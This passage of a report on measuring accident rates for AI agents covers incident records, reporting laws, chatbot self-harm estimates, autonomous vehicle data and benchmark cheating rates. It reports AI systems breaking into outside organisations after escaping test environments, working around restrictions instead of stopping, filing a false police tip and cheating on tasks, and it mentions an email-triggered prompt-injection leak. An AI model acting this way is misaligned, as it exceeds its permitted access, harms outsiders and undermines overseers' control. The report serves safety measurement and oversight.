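But voluntary reports cannot provide the accident count needed to calculate a rate. NASA warns that its reports do not show how often problems happen or give a stable trend. Calculating a rate takes compulsory reports of every accident above a fixed threshold, as Britain required for boiler explosions from 1882.

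### Who or what caused the harm

An agent can do damage because it makes a mistake, because its user asks for something harmful, or because an attacker tricks it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that ordinary computer security assumes that an attacker exploits a system and that the system's operator is the victim. But when an agent breaks into another organisation's computers on its own, the victim is an outsider and there may be no attacker.

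Mistakes and successful attacks should be counted separately because mistakes depend on how much work agents do, while successful attacks also depend on how often attackers try. Failed attempts usually go unreported, which is partly why Mengesha and colleagues could not determine the trend for AI-enabled cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

Even with a clear rule, the cause is often debatable. Kumar and colleagues marked the agent's role as uncertain in 113 records. Excluding those records reduces the number of events in which an agent's own action caused harm from 124 to 100.

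Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the records that an investigator would need to settle such cases:

- **Activity logs** contain the user's request, the web pages and documents the agent read, any reasoning it wrote out, and its actions.
- **System documentation** identifies the exact model version and recent changes to it. For serious accidents, investigators may also need access to the system to recreate what happened.
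- **Tool records** show what the agent could do, how it got access, and the state of each tool before and after the accident.

Published accounts of the Copilot leak reported that an email had triggered it but did not explain why the model followed the email's instructions, so outsiders could not judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

Logs can also expire before anyone knows there was an accident. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some approved customers could choose to have nothing stored. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases.

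The same records would make it possible to match each accident to the right measure of exposure. Calculating a rate per irreversible action requires knowing which accidents came from irreversible actions, but the tools available to the agent are unknown in all 487 of Kumar and colleagues' records, and too few sources include whether the damage could be reversed.

### The chance that anyone reports an accident

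An accident enters the count only if someone notices and reports it:

recorded accidents = exposure × accident rate × chance of being recorded

If exposure triples, the accident rate halves and the chance that an accident is recorded doubles, recorded accidents triple while actual accidents rise by only half. If the chance of recording stayed constant, recorded and actual accidents would change by the same percentage, so the trend could be measured without knowing that chance. But a new law, a well-publicised accident or better monitoring can change it.

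Companies' automatic monitoring misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Some harm may be visible only to the person it affects, who may not know that an agent was involved.

### What the law requires companies to report

As of December 2026, the European Union and California have laws that require AI developers to report certain serious events. New York's law takes effect in 2027.

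| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California, SB-53 | Frontier developers, which make the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
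| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, from 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition excludes near misses. The European Commission's *Article 73* counts reporting deadlines from the day the company becomes aware of the incident, so there is no reporting deadline for an accident that nobody notices.

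Article 73 has had little effect so far. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, but amendments described in the institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delay the rules on which systems count as high-risk until December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. The European Commission also had to issue guidance on reporting by August 2025, but published only a draft that September, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

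The amendments put the Commission's AI Office in charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the Office will also receive those companies' serious incident reports. Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code appear to be such systems, though most of their work would fall outside the high-risk categories.

California's definition of a critical safety incident covers four situations:

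- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

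Only the last of these can happen without harm, and none clearly covers an agent that deletes a customer's database. New York adopted the same definition after dropping an earlier one that required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. These definitions could eventually produce a count of disasters, but it would include few ordinary agent accidents.

None of the laws requires authorities to publish individual reports, although California must produce an anonymised yearly summary from 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no AI-specific reporting duties anywhere else as of May 2026. Wei and Heim's November 2025 list also included South Korea and China. China requires AI services to report illegal content, but these reports would add little to a count of accidents because they concern what a system writes.

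The first dispute over the EU's AI rules involved agents. In summer 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office judged the documents both companies had volunteered to be insufficient and asked for more information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

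Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the law required OpenAI's report. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that it did, but that future incidents of this kind may fall outside the law. If companies reach different conclusions, their incident counts will not be comparable.

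### A rate for conversations about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues came closest to an accident rate for general-purpose AI, though for chatbots rather than agents. They first specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. They call the trend "mitigating" if exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, even if total harm grows, and "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure both rise.

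They applied this to conversations in which American users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and estimated how often the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them. No public source gives either number. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to their estimates of all weekly American chatbot users, which were 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

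The harm estimates are based on OpenAI's test results on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. By these estimates, chatbots gave an undesirable response in 60 percent of cases until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.67-fold |
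| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 0.56 of its earlier level |

The paper inverts the fraction in the last calculation, printing it as 3/1.7 = 0.55. It should be 1.67/3 = 0.56, so the rate fell by 44 percent while the number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds. The decline-to-growth ratio is 0.54, about the same as for British railways between the 1860s and 1934.

The estimates are rough. The researchers assumed that each harm figure could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5. If these errors are independent, the 95 percent range for the later rate is 0.18 to 1.7 times the earlier rate, so the rate may have risen. The paper gives a 58.6 percent chance that the trend was mitigating, 9.8 percent that it was escalating, and 31.6 percent that the data are inconclusive.

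The yearly totals also don't show a sharp change during 2025. On the paper's assumptions, weekly users roughly tripled between December 2024 and December 2025, while the harmful share fell from 60 percent to 8 percent. December 2025 would therefore have had less than half as many harmful conversations as December 2024, although the yearly total rose.

The harmful shares are probably too high for ordinary conversations, because OpenAI measured them on difficult ones. This affects the level more than the trend if the shares are too high by the same factor each year. The researchers also had to assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like OpenAI's. That assumption became more important as OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80 to 60 percent.

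### Autonomous vehicles

California collects the data needed to calculate an accident rate for autonomous vehicles. Companies that test them on public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year, or face penalties.

Autonomous vehicles can also be compared with human drivers by crashes per mile. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared 56.7 million miles of its service up to January 2025 with human driving in the same cities. They reported 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Comparing serious crashes is fairer than comparing minor ones, which human drivers often do not report. But serious crashes are rare, so the size of the reduction is uncertain, and the analysis comes from the company itself.

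*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses the California reports to check the AI Incident Database. The study sorts each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", once using the database and once using the compulsory reports. The two methods agreed in 15.3 percent of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was:

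(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The monthly counts were also almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.123. Allowing for late news reports raised the correlation to at most 0.199, with a delay of two months, and that was not statistically significant.

The database and the California reports differ mainly because most collisions never become news. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while California received up to 22 reports. Some of the difference was inevitable, because the database had no incidents in 54 percent of the months, and the study assigns such months to a phase that never occurred in the California reports. The database also contains a few events from outside California.

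News-based counts of agent accidents are probably even less complete. A collision on a public street has witnesses and leaves a damaged car, while a company can restore a deleted file without telling anyone.

Reliable exposure data helps even when the accident count is poor. From December 2020 to November 2024, recorded incidents stayed almost flat, while incidents per million autonomous miles fell by about 0.023 a month. The study suggests that growing use, not worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. But the fall could easily be due to chance, since random variation alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 27 percent of the time.

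### Test results and company disclosures

In a test, the tester knows the exposure because they choose how many runs to make. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
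| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These are not accident rates. Cheating in a test harms nobody, and the scenarios may give agents more opportunities to cheat than ordinary work does. To turn a test result into an accident rate, an analyst would need two more numbers:

accident rate = share of runs with the dangerous situation × share of those in which the agent fails × share of failures that cause harm

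If one real run in 1,000 offered a similar opportunity to cheat, and one act of cheating in 100 harmed someone, Claude Fable 5.2 would have 0.41 accidents per million runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash would have 6.3. Both fractions are guesses, and if each were ten times too low, the accident rates would be 100 times higher. The ranking could also change, since customers may give different models different work.

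The number of scenarios also limits the precision of the results. If each scenario had the same number of runs, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4 percent. A score of 4.1 percent could therefore describe a model that cheats occasionally in every scenario or one that cheats mostly in a single scenario. Extra runs of the same scenarios would not show how the model behaves in others.

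Tests can also miss whole classes of accident. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests, and found that every one involved an attacker's hidden instructions. An agent could pass all of them and still delete a database by mistake. In the catalogue, 87 of the 92 failures that involved no attacker caused real harm.

Developers have also disclosed real accidents, but not how much the models were used, which is needed to calculate a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real.

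In October 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Usually the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. One model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune and The Business Times, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

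Neither disclosure gives the number of runs in which such an action could have happened. The rate was one in 2,500 if the four break-ins came from 10,000 test runs with internet access, and one in 250,000 if they came from a million. Chance adds much less uncertainty than the missing number of runs, since four observed events are compatible with a long-run average of about 1 to 10 over the same number of runs. Both rates would apply only to security tests, and a rate for customers' use would need its own count of incidents and measure of use.

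Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. There should be fewer such accidents now because the models have almost no opportunity to cause them, but the drop will not be evidence that the models have become safer.

Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September 2026. Disclosures like these are also a poor way to compare companies, because a company that searches its logs carefully will find more accidents than one that doesn't. A low number may mean safer agents or weaker monitoring.

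### The figures that would make a rate possible

Developers could make it possible to calculate a basic accident rate by publishing five numbers every three months for each model version and product. The values here are invented.

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Runs | 200 million |
| Irreversible actions | 40 million |
| Accidents that the company's monitoring found | 60 |
| Accidents that customers or other people reported | 50 |
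| Accidents in both groups | 30 |

The last three numbers can be used to estimate how many accidents went unrecorded. Monitoring found 30 of the 50 accidents that people reported, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all accidents, the 60 it found imply a total of 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100. The company knows of 80 (110 reports minus 30 duplicates), so about 20 went unrecorded. With 100 accidents, the rate is 0.5 per million runs, or 2.5 per million irreversible actions if all the accidents came from such actions.

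This method, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that monitoring and people detect accidents independently. In practice both are more likely to detect large accidents than small ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Separate estimates for each level of severity would reduce the error, so the accident counts need to be split by severity as well as by whether the agent, a user or an attacker was responsible.

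Companies may object that the totals would reveal how fast their business is growing. They could round the number of runs to one significant figure, which would change the calculated rate by at most 50%, far less than the hundredfold uncertainty in the break-in example.

Because the developer often cannot see what an agent changed, customers would have to report accidents, giving the model version and an identifier for the run. When a company builds an agent on its own model, the AI Office can already order the company to provide information, explain its systems and preserve records, and can fine it for false or incomplete answers. The Act limits the use of this information to the Act's purposes and does not require the Office to publish accident or exposure totals.
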